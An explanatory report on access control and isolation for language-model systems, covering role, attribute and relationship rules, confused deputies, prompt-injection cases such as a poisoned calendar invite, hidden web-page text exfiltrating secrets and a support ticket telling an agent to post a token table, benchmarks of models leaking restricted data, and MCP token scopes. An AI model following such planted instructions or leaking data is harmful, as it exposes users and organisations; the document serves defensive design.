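# Access control and isolation for the data, tools and logs that language-model systems can reach

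## Background: language models with tools, roles and permissions

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which data and functions. Operating systems, databases and office software have relied on it for decades. It now also matters for large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write text of their own, because organisations connect them to data and tools that need protection. On its own, a model can only write text using what it learned in training. It can also answer from current or private material if it is connected to a document store, and trigger a payment or an email if it is connected to software tools.

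Every such connection gives the system authority, and the system's logs keep copies of much of what passes through. Organisations limit that authority with permissions, which are rules about who may do what, and with isolation, which leaves no path to the protected data.

### A hospital assistant

For example, a hospital might run an assistant for physicians and billing clerks. The assistant can search a corpus of letters, guidelines, contracts and price lists, which the hospital has split into 10,000 short passages. Physicians may read all of them, while clerks may read 500, mostly about prices and billing rules. The assistant has three tools besides document search, and the hospital's policy for all four fits in a small table.

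| Tool | Physician | Billing clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Search documents | 10,000 passages | 500 passages |
| Read a patient record | yes | no |
| Issue a refund | no | yes |
| Send email | yes | yes |

Every request leaves a trace, a linked record of all the model calls and tool calls that went into answering it.

Suppose a clerk asks whether the hospital charged a patient twice for a scan and, if so, wants the assistant to refund the second charge and email the patient. The request goes through roughly these steps:

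1. The clerk signs in. This establishes who the clerk is (authentication) and settles nothing yet about what the clerk may do (authorization).
2. Software searches the corpus, a step known as retrieval. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual method. An embedding model has already turned each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It now does the same to the question, and the software picks out the nearest passages, often re-ranks them, and pastes the text of the best few into the model's input.
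3. The model receives its context, meaning all the text before it when it produces its next output: the developer's instructions with a list of tools, the clerk's question and the retrieved passages. It writes either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request with named arguments. Here that is a refund, with an invoice number and an amount.
4. Ordinary software carries out the call. The model has only written some text. Money moves because a program takes that text to the billing system along with a credential that the billing system accepts.
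5. The software appends the result to the context and runs the model again, which now writes a call to the email tool. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe this loop as the standard design of an agent: call a tool, append the result, repeat until the model produces a final answer.
6. The system stores the trace, with the question, the passages, the arguments, the results and the answer in it.

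Data can cross a permission boundary at three points on this route: retrieval, tool calls and the trace. Retrieval selects passages by similarity in meaning, regardless of permission, so a search over all 10,000 passages may well put a physician's letter about the scan into a clerk's context. Among the tool calls, a refund changes the hospital's accounts, an email sends text outside the hospital, and a call to the record tool returns text that the clerk could never have opened directly. The trace of a physician's request may contain most of a patient's record, yet an engineer who debugs the assistant is neither a physician nor a clerk.

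The processing between these points does little to enforce access control, because the model has no built-in partition between one passage in its context and the rest. Kim and colleagues note that every piece of the input can influence the output, and that it is hard to measure how much influence any one piece had.

### Roles, permissions and sessions

A principal is anything that can hold permissions in a computer system. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* also calls it the "unit of accountability", because responsibility for an action can be assigned to it. The clerk is a principal, and so is the assistant if the hospital gives it its own account.

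Role-based access control (RBAC) puts a layer between principals and permissions. The usual definitions come from Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; NIST lists a 2012 text, INCITS 359-2012, as the current standard. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects, such as "read" on "patient record". A role is a job function that carries some authority. Two relations then hold the whole policy:

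- UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, the pairs that assign users to roles
- PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, the pairs that assign permissions to roles

Both are many-to-many. Nobody receives a permission directly, so a user's permissions are the union over the roles that the user holds:

permissions(u) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every role r with (u, r) ∈ UA

The main benefit of roles is less administrative work. If 300 clerks each need the same 20 permissions, granting them directly takes 6,000 entries, but granting them to a role and assigning each clerk that role takes 320. When a clerk moves to another department, an administrator can remove all 20 permissions by deleting one entry.

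In the 2001 model, a user's permissions are the union of the permissions of their roles. The model has no negative permissions, so one role can't remove what another grants, and a physician who also covers billing two days a week has every "yes" in the table above. In a session, however, the user activates only some of their assigned roles and has only the permissions of those roles, so on billing days the physician can work without permission to open records. Ferraiolo and colleagues also define separation of duty as a pair consisting of a set of roles and a number n. In the static form no user may hold n or more roles from the set, and in the dynamic form no session may activate n or more of them. They define a user as a human being "for simplicity reasons", but remark that one could extend the definition to machines or "intelligent autonomous agents".

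### The same shared folder under three kinds of rule

Roles are one of three common ways to write a policy. An example from the documentation of OpenFGA, a software package for permission checks, shows how the three differ. Anne owns an engineering folder, Beth may view everything in it, and Carl may view only one document in it, the roadmap. Suppose also that Carl works in sales.

With roles, an administrator creates an "engineering reader" role, gives it permission to read each document in the folder, and assigns it to Anne and Beth. Anne needs a second role to manage the folder. Neither role fits Carl, so he needs his own, "roadmap reader". Each further exception requires another role, until there are nearly as many roles as people.

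Attribute-based access control replaces the assignments with a condition. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as evaluating attributes of the user, the object, the operation and sometimes the circumstances against a policy. For example, a rule might let anyone whose department is engineering view any document labelled engineering. A new engineer then gets access on the first day without anyone editing a rule or a document, but somebody has to keep the attributes correct. Carl's case is again difficult, because labelling the roadmap "open to sales" lets in the rest of the sales department along with him.

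Relationship-based access control stores facts about who and what is connected to which object, and works out permissions by following the connections. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar* (2019), describe the system behind sharing in Google's Drive, Calendar and YouTube, which stores entries meaning "user U has relation R to object O". In a notation close to theirs, the folder needs four:

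- `folder:engineering#owner@anne`
- `folder:engineering#viewer@beth`
- `document:roadmap#parent@folder:engineering`
- `document:roadmap#viewer@carl`

One general rule lets a folder's owner view it, and another lets anyone who can view a folder view each document inside. Beth has access to the roadmap through its parent folder, while Carl has access through his own entry, which covers nothing else. The approach works at scale. When Pang and colleagues wrote about Zanzibar, it held more than two trillion access lists and answered over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

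OpenFGA's *Authorization Concepts* says that RBAC "breaks down with hierarchy, sharing, or multi-tenancy" (several customers on one system). OpenFGA implements the Zanzibar model, so it is not a neutral source, and the NIST model does allow hierarchies of roles, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of a junior one. But the NIST model has no natural way to represent a hierarchy of documents, or a fact about one person and one object. The hospital, for example, could easily use roles to express "physicians may read patient records", but "physicians may read the records of patients they are treating" would need a role for every patient. A relation called "treats" expresses this in one rule. Many organisations will want roles for the broad division of labour and more specific rules within those roles.

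### Least privilege and complete mediation

Access rules of any form can allow too much. Least privilege is the principle that every person and program should have only the permissions its task needs, so that a mistake or a break-in does limited damage. A role usually allows far more than a given task needs. The clerk's role covers refunds on every invoice and email to any address, but the clerk's request needs only one refund on one invoice and one email to one patient.

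For ordinary software, a developer can close much of that gap in advance because the program does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task isn't known until the user states it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box, and nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent's context may contain text from strangers. Current practice falls far short of such task-specific policies. According to Kim and colleagues, agents by default run as a single principal with full access to all their tools. Christodorescu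 and colleagues count at least four of the eleven real attacks they analyse as violations of least privilege.

A narrow rule still gives little protection if some requests are never checked against it. Complete mediation is the requirement that every access to every object goes through a check, at what security engineers call an enforcement point. The obvious way to fail this requirement is to overlook a route to the data. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* relays a case from the security firm NordLayer in which an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from the company's internal documentation. The official connection, which used the Model Context Protocol (an open standard for linking models to tools and data), appeared to block the request. The employee then asked whether an API token (a credential for programs) would provide another route, and the token gave access to the pages.

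An access check can also happen too late or use outdated permissions. Pang and colleagues call one version of this the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to put new documents in it. If the system checks Bob's access against a copy of the permissions from before the removal, Bob can read the new documents. An assistant that searches a copy of a document store has the same problem whenever its copy of the permissions is out of date.

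### Confused deputies and planted instructions

Some failures occur even when an access check works as designed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler, which customers ran on their own code, had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one customer named it as the output file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

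The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program that someone without authority gets to use its own authority for them. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and its own licence, with no way to state which one it was using for a given file. The hospital could easily create the same problem. If the assistant connects to the patient database through one account that can read every record, a clerk who isn't allowed to see a patient's diagnosis could get it by asking the assistant, because the database would check the permissions of the assistant's account and not the clerk's.

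In that case the user makes the request. In indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a document, web page or tool result that the model later reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this attack on Bing's chat assistant and other systems in *Not what you've signed up for*, and attributed it to these applications not clearly separating data from instructions. An attacker therefore doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to put text where the model will read it.

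The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports a flaw, since fixed, that Miggo Security found in Google's assistant, Gemini. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an innocent question about the day's meetings. Gemini then read the calendar, including the invitation, and created a new event containing a summary of the victim's private meetings. In many company set-ups, the attacker could see that event. Gemini was allowed to read the victim's calendar and create events in it, so a check of each action against the victim's permissions would have allowed both.

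Planted text has no effect until the system reads it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) mainly examines whether that happens with realistic document collections and natural queries. An attacker can improve the odds by writing a passage that resembles a likely question, because the search favors passages similar to the query. Models vary greatly in how they respond once they read the planted text. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* (2025) describes tests by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg on an agent that could search both the web and a company's internal files. The researchers used white text on a white web page to hide instructions to look up a stored secret and send it to an outside server. They made 1,068 different attempts on each model. Some models resisted nearly all of them, others complied consistently, and larger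 models were not reliably safer.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model be treated as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the technology does not itself distinguish instructions from data. On this view, it is sensible to assume that the model will sometimes be confused and to limit what it can reach when it is.

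### Permission and isolation

A permission is a rule that something must apply correctly on every request. Isolation instead removes the path between the system and the resource. Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as separation into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible". In the internal documentation case, the company had a rule on one connection. If the machine running the assistant had been unable to reach the documentation server over the network, the employee's token would have been useless.

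The hospital has the same choice over its corpus. It can keep all 10,000 passages in one index and filter each clerk's results, but then a bug in the filter can expose the other 9,500. Or it can give the clerks' assistant a separate index of only their 500 passages. A clerk's search then can't return a physician's letter, however it is worded, because the index contains no physicians' letters.

The distinction between the two is less sharp in practice than in the definition. Somebody has to decide which passages go into the small index, and somebody can misconfigure a network barrier as easily as a role. But people make those decisions once, ahead of time, so nobody has to make them during a request, when an attacker's text may already be in the context. Isolation cannot make narrow exceptions, such as letting a clerk see one letter for one disputed bill. It also doesn't help where the work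 requires access. Clerks issue refunds, so their assistant has to reach the refund system, and the hospital must use a rule to control what it does there.

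## Whether a model can enforce permissions itself

The simplest way to give the hospital's assistant a permission system is to tell the model the rules. The software searches all 10,000 passages for every user and puts the best matches into the context. In the instructions, the developer tells the model that the user is a billing clerk, that clerks may not see clinical information, and that it must leave such information out of its answer. The developer can also list the tools a clerk may use. The system has no other control to keep the clerk from seeing the physicians' letters.

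This design is attractive because the hospital doesn't have to label passages or build a second index, and it can change the policy by editing a paragraph. A model can also share only part of a document. Suppose the only record of how many scans a patient had is a letter that also gives the diagnosis. A document filter has to withhold or release the whole letter, but a model could answer "one scan, on 3 March" without revealing the diagnosis. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) argues that simple filtering by clearance level can harm both performance and privacy, and proposes that models follow access rules themselves.

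This design is weak because the model guarding the data also reads text that an attacker can write. The model may follow instructions anywhere in its context, whereas a database's permission check does not act on instructions in the records it protects. For example, a clerk can type "I'm covering for one of the physicians today", or a supplier can hide an instruction in an invoice that ends up in the corpus. The design can also fail without an attacker if the model misjudges whether a fact is clinical.

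### Refusing forbidden database queries

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow permission rules when translating questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They used two public collections of databases and questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles, ranging from one that may read everything to one that may read a few tables. They then used an ordinary program to determine which of about 55,000 combinations of question and role the policy allowed.

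The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model reads the policy and the question, then writes either a query or "Access Denied". In the second, one model writes the query, ignoring permissions, and another checks it against the policy. The third uses a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of permitted and forbidden questions from Spider. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini in the first two designs and for Mistral 7B, the better of two fine-tuned models, in the third.

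| Design | Forbidden requests refused (Spider / BIRD) | Refusals that were correct (Spider / BIRD) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 70.8% / 76.2% | 91.2% / 64.9% |
| Second model as verifier | 86.2% / 94.7% | 89.3% / 77.5% |
| Fine-tuned on Spider | 92.9% / 80.7% | 93.6% / 56.2% |

The verifier cut the share of forbidden Spider requests that got through from 29% to 14%. Fine-tuning did better on Spider but transferred poorly to BIRD, where 44% of the requests the model refused came from people who had permission. All three designs did worse with longer policies. On BIRD, the verifier design's F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

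Klisura and colleagues also cite OrgAccess, an earlier synthetic benchmark of organisational hierarchies and permissions. Even GPT-4.1 struggled on it to follow several interacting rules. Both results suggest that a realistic policy, with many roles and exceptions, is harder for a model to follow than a short test policy.

For databases, there is little reason to have a model enforce permissions. The program that produced the correct answers only had to compare a query's tables and columns with a list, and database software can make the same comparison and refuse any query that isn't permitted.

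### Fine-tuning on an organisation's roles

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on two invented organisations with 20 roles each. One has a chief executive who supervises everybody directly, and the other has department managers in between. Each model received a role and a request and had to grant or deny access.

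ModernBERT Large, a small text classifier, had the best accuracy on requests adapted from an existing dataset, at 90.0%. Llama 3.1 8B had the best accuracy on requests that a language model had written for each role, at 89.3%. But these figures include permitted requests, which are easier to classify correctly. The two models granted about 19% and 25% of the forbidden requests, respectively.

Their errors depended heavily on the requester's role. Both models refused 99.8% of requests from roles that didn't exist in the organisation, but only 81% and 75% of requests from real roles that lacked permission. The lower figures are the relevant ones, because most improper requests in a hospital would come from people with real roles, such as a clerk asking for something only a physician may see. Models that wrote full answers instead of a yes or no did worse, with best accuracies of 80% and 85%.

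Almheiri and colleagues also tested false claims of authority, such as a user claiming to be authorised as chief executive. Llama 3.2 3B handled 70% of these correctly, and 87% after training on similar attacks. The researchers did not study how to add or change roles after training. Such a change takes one new entry in the hospital's permission table, but a fine-tuned model may need retraining.

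### What an error rate means

A model with a high refusal rate can still make many disclosures. If it correctly refuses a share r of forbidden requests, n such requests lead to about n(1 − r) disclosures. At a 99% refusal rate, 1,000 forbidden requests lead to about 10 disclosures. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − rⁿ, which exceeds 50% after 69 attempts at the same refusal rate.

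These calculations assume that requests resemble those in the test, but an attacker can choose what to ask. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it, and even repeating a failed request unchanged may work. *Agentic security*, a post by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that the same prompt can produce a compliant response once and a violation the next time. A document filter also makes mistakes, usually because someone mislabelled a document. But such a mistake doesn't depend on how a user phrases a question, and correcting the label fixes it for every later request.

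*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested models on 200 deliberately difficult tasks, in each of which the tool that best fitted the request was one the model was not allowed to use. Even when the prompt listed the permitted tools, Llama 3.1 8B picked a forbidden tool in 4.0% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37.0%. When the task included a false claim of authority, such as "I'm the CFO", the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 22%. The test required the models to call a tool, so they couldn't decline, and the rates may be lower in normal use. When software removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it, the rate was necessarily zero.

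### Results on 2026 models

Most of the models above are small or old, and some newer ones are much better at refusing. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests what models do when instructions conflict, and includes a score out of 100 for controlling disclosure. Gemma 4 31B scored 99.3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 95.5, but Grok 4.20, also a newer model, scored only 68.5.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tests models against attackers who adjust their approach over several turns. In four scenarios where the attacker wanted confidential data, such as a card number in a log, attacks succeeded in none of 60 tries against GPT-5.4, one against Opus and three against Gemini. These results are good evidence that casual attempts will usually fail. But a model with a true failure rate of nearly 5% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of no failures in 60 tries.

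Models can also leak information when no one is attacking them. *MuPPET* (2026) tests assistants that remember private facts about a user and take part in group conversations. Frontier models did better than small open ones, but every model tested leaked in a substantial fraction of conversations. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that models leaked more as conversations went on and when they prioritized completing the task. Both papers test personal privacy rather than job roles, but an assistant resolving a long case for a clerk is in a similar position.

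A model can even give away information that it never states. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models were told not to reveal a certain word and then wrote stories. A guesser choosing between two options did better than chance on stories by several models, and was right 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, but did no better than chance for GPT-5.4. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that eight leading models refused every direct request for a secret in their context, yet an attacker could often infer it from their answers to harmless requests. Keeping the secret out of the context addresses this problem, while better refusals don't.

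### Documents that mix permitted and forbidden facts

The case for using a model's judgement is stronger where document-level rules work badly. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations can't realistically divide millions of documents into pieces with one permission each. Its authors want a model to read the whole document and adjust the detail of its answer to the user's role.

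One test used 2,114 clinical records, each with six layers of information, from the patient's identity up to the treatment plan. Administrative staff were allowed to see two layers, support staff four, and nurses and doctors all six. When these rules were only in the prompt, three open models revealed at least one forbidden fact in 45% to 58% of answers. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, using other models to score each answer. An answer gained points for a level of detail that suited the role and lost points for forbidden facts, including paraphrases and rounded figures. After training, the share of answers with leaks fell to 10% for Qwen 2.5 14B, 27% for Gemma 3 12B and 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. A third of the questions came from staff who were allowed to see everything, so the rates for restricted staff were higher than these averages.

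Neither prompting stronger models nor filtering the answers afterwards closed the gap. However, Srivastav and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences and assume that the policy stays fixed after training. Their method also needs training records divided into layers. They suggest that keyword rules or a language model could do the dividing. If such a division were reliable enough, the hospital could apply it to every letter in advance and store a version for clerks, so the assistant would have no clinical facts to withhold from them.

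Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, intervene inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations for the same question and document with and without a statement of the user's permissions. Most of the difference lay along a few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT learns a matrix R that picks out a small set of such directions, and changes an activation h as follows:

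h′ = h + αRᵀ(Wₖz + bₖ − z), where z = Rh

Here z is the part of the activation related to permissions. The method learns Wₖ and bₖ from examples of correct answers at permission level k, and α sets the strength of the change. If α is too small, forbidden facts still leak, and if it is too large, the model also suppresses permitted facts.

On documents from a medical management system, leakage with only a rule in the prompt was 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. PERMIT reduced these rates to 0.0% and 2.5%, with little extra delay. When users told Llama to pretend they were administrators, it leaked in 14.0% of cases with the prompt alone and 1.0% with PERMIT. However, PERMIT requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a commercial model usually won't have. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access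 control.

In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and put checks around it. A language model compares each question with a description of the user's role, and later checks the answer in the same way. Between these steps, another model checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. They tested the system on 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each available to certain kinds of character. The best version made the right decision on 85% of 389 questions, compared with 91% for a plain filter that matched roles to document labels.

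Some of the plain filter's errors arose because the model already knew the game and answered from memory, which is unlikely to happen with private patient letters. But a role could see either all of a spell's description or none of it, so the test didn't include the mixed documents where a check like ARBITER should have an advantage. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that ARBITER does not yet perform well enough for deployment.

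### When to add a model check

Industry guidance from 2026 rejects the prompt as a security control. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and that "the model is never the control". According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they want a company's existing permission system to filter records before those records reach the model's context. AWS sells security products, but the measurements support its advice. AWS accepts that specialised AI agents might replace some fixed controls over time.

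A model check is a sensible second layer when ordinary software has already removed everything the role may never see, but the remaining documents still contain details the user doesn't need. For example, the hospital might let clerks open certain discharge letters to confirm dates and procedures, and have a model leave out remarks about the patient's family. If the model fails, the clerk sees a remark in a letter that clerks were already allowed to open, but still can't open the other physicians' letters.

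The check should be able to remove text or refuse a request, but never to grant access. An attacker who fools it then gains nothing beyond what the first layer allowed. The hospital has to accept that the check will wrongly refuse some requests and that another model call adds delay. Where even one disclosure would be serious, as with psychiatric notes, the text should not be in the model's context when a clerk is using it.

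## Whose credentials the system uses, and how little they can cover

If a model can't reliably enforce permissions, the systems behind its tools have to do it. When the assistant requests a refund, the billing system approves or rejects it based only on the request and the credential sent with it. That credential is usually an access token, a string that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. These limits are often scopes, named permissions such as `refunds:write`. Many web services issue such tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program access to their account without giving it their password.

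The hospital can choose the credential in three ways, and the choice determines what the billing system is still able to check.

### A shared account, the clerk's token or an exchanged token

The simplest choice is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The assistant uses the same account for every request, which can make it a confused deputy. The assistant's software could add the clerk's name to a request, but the billing system could not verify it, so the assistant's own code has to do every check on the user.

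Alternatively, the assistant can pass on the token that the clerk received at sign-in. The billing system can then apply the clerk's permissions, and it would refuse a physician who asked for a refund. But it can't distinguish the assistant from the clerk, so it can't give the assistant fewer permissions. Any system that receives the token can also use it on other systems that accept it. An attacker who breaks into the email server might find tokens there that also work for issuing refunds.

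In a token exchange, the assistant trades proof of the clerk's sign-in for a new token that names both the clerk and the assistant. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a page for Python programmers, works through an example with a finance agent. With the hospital's names in place of the original ones, the main fields would be:

- `sub` (the user): the clerk
- `client_id` (the program): the hospital assistant
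- `resource` (the server where the token works): the billing server
- `scope` (the permission): `refunds:write`
- `exp` (the expiry time): 300 seconds from now

The table shows which checks remain possible at the billing system.

| Can the billing system check... | Service account | Clerk's token passed along | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether this clerk may issue refunds? | no | yes | yes |
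| whether the assistant may issue refunds? | yes | no | yes |
| whether the token is meant for the billing system? | yes | no | yes |
| whether the task calls for this refund? | no | no | only as far as the scopes show it |

### A service credential at Supabase

A 2025 demonstration shows how a powerful shared credential can get around a database's access rules. Supabase, which provides databases to software developers, offers row-level security, which lets them set rules for which rows of a table each user may read or change. Researchers at General Analysis considered a developer who connects the coding tool Cursor to such a database and asks it to list the latest support tickets. Cursor used a credential called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level rules (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*).

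Customers write support tickets, so an attacker can put instructions in one. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* quotes a ticket in which an attacker tells the agent to read a table called `integration_tokens` and post its full contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker can then open the ticket and read the secrets.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak of this kind and that its row-level rules remain fully in force. It acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privilege. Both can be true, because the database can apply its rules correctly and still exempt `service_role` from them. Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow embedded commands, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now recommends never connecting an agent directly to production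 data, and it has announced plans for tokens with permissions for individual tools and data.

Using the developer's own credential might not have prevented the attack, since a developer can often read every table in the project. But listing support tickets requires access only to the ticket table. With a credential limited to that table, the model could not have read the secrets, whatever instructions the ticket contained.

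### The user's rights, the agent's rights and the task's grant

An agent's authority should therefore meet three conditions at once:

allowed = R(user) ∩ R(agent) ∩ G(task)

R(user) is everything the user may do, R(agent) is everything the hospital lets the assistant do for anyone, and G(task) is what the current task requires. For the clerk's request, R(user) contains refunds, email and searches over 500 passages. R(agent) also contains patient records, because physicians use the same assistant, but the intersection with R(user) excludes them. R(agent) can also leave out actions that R(user) contains. For example, the hospital might let clerks cancel an invoice by hand but not through the assistant. G(task) then narrows the permissions to one refund on one invoice and one email to one patient.

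A service account enforces only R(agent), and a forwarded token enforces only R(user). An exchanged token can enforce both, plus whatever part of G(task) its scopes can express.

Scopes usually express little of what a task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, while a task implies particular values, such as the amount and the recipient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five places to apply least privilege: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call contains, how much data comes back, and what authority a sub-agent inherits. The scope `refunds:write` helps with the choice of tool but does not limit which invoice the assistant refunds, so another component has to check the call's arguments.

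Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, examined 62 ordinary apps from Google's marketplace for its office software and judged that 50 requested more access to data under this system than they needed. They inferred each app's needs from its description, so some of these judgements may be wrong. But the cause is often clear. For example, an app that extracts travel plans from flight confirmations has to request all of a user's email, because Gmail offers no narrower permission that would work. In a separate test, the 100 participants were 56% to 78% less likely to deny fine-grained requests than conventional ones.

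Someone or something also has to determine G(task) while the agent is working. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a fixed ceiling for each role, a classifier that estimates what the task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions. If the classifier makes a mistake, the agent still can't exceed the ceiling. *Beyond OAuth* instead derives permission for specific operations from the user's request. On the benchmark published with it, the method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that it can be unclear how to divide a request into permissions, and that an attacker who manipulates the prompt may obtain broader permissions than the user intended.

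### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the assistant's software that calls them. MCP's *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026 contains the current rules for credentials.

Authorization is optional under these rules, so a server that lets anyone call its tools can still conform to the protocol. A web server that supports authorization should follow the specification, while a server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from the machine's settings.

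With authorization switched on, the assistant's first call to the billing server would go roughly like this:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses with the status code 401 and gives the address of a file about itself. It should also name the scopes that the call requires.
2. The client reads the file and finds the authorization server, the system that issues tokens for the billing server.
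3. The client opens a sign-in page in the clerk's browser. Its request names the billing server and the scopes it wants.
4. The clerk signs in and approves. The authorization server sends back a one-time code, which the client trades for an access token.
5. The client repeats the call with the token. The billing server checks that the authorization server issued the token for this server and no other.

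The server must not accept any other token or pass any token on. To contact the hospital's bank, the billing server must get a separate token from the bank. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists several risks of forwarding unchecked tokens. The server may be unable to tell its clients apart, the logs of the system behind it may show requests as coming from the wrong program, and a thief with a stolen token could use the server as a relay.

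These rules forbid the assistant from forwarding the clerk's sign-in token, but they don't forbid service accounts. The billing server could check the clerk's token correctly and then use a single account with full access for everything behind it, which would recreate the confused deputy problem at the billing server.

Security Best Practices describes a related attack on servers that connect to another company's service. Suppose a server uses one fixed identity there for all its clients, and the other company records the user's approval of that identity in a browser cookie. An attacker registers a new client with the server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the other company finds the cookie and skips its consent page, and the resulting authorization code goes to the attacker. To prevent this, the server has to ask the user for consent separately for each client.

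A valid token may also lack a scope that a call needs. In that case the server should refuse with status code 403 and name the scopes the operation requires, so that the client can request them. Security Best Practices lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake. For example, a clerk whose token has the scope `refunds:write` may still not be allowed to refund a particular invoice.

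### How a grant grows

When a server refuses a call for lack of a scope, the client doesn't ask only for the missing one. It should ask for the union of the scopes it requested before and the scopes the server has just named. If Gₙ is the set of scopes requested after n refusals and Cₙ is the set named in refusal n, then:

Gₙ = Gₙ₋₁ ∪ Cₙ

Suppose a clerk makes three requests in one afternoon.

| Clerk's request | Scopes the server names | Scopes the client asks for |
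|---|---|---|
| Look up an invoice | `invoices:read` | `invoices:read` |
| Refund a charge | `refunds:write` | `invoices:read`, `refunds:write` |
| Correct a price list | `prices:write` | `invoices:read`, `refunds:write`, `prices:write` |

If the clerk next asks what a scan costs, the assistant looks it up with a token that can also issue refunds and change prices. An instruction hidden in the price list could then cause the assistant to do either.

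The client requests the union because a server may name only the scopes for the current call. If the client requested only those, it would lose its earlier permissions and have to ask for them again. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the rule as a clarification for agents that work over long periods and need more privileges as they go. But the procedure has no step for giving a scope back when a task ends, so the grant shrinks only if the client starts afresh or the authorization server issues less than the client requested.

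Letting a token gain permissions during a single task seems to do little harm, at least when scopes are finely divided. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, simulated 23,448 sequences of two to eight operations, each within one Google service. A program that took the narrowest permission available at each step ended with a smallest possible set for the whole sequence in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. The bigger problem is a token that is kept after its task ends. The hospital could deal with this by making the client discard its token and its list of scopes after each request, though this would require more round trips to the authorization server.

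A grant can also be too large from the start. If the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client asks for every scope the server has published. Security Best Practices defends this by saying that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, so the authorization server and the user should decide. It also warns servers against publishing every scope they have. If a server does so and lists no scopes in its refusal, clients will request all of them when they first connect.

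The user is a weak safeguard in that case. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those prompts were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. But people who approve nearly everything are unlikely to notice when a prompt includes an unnecessary scope.

### Central control through the employer

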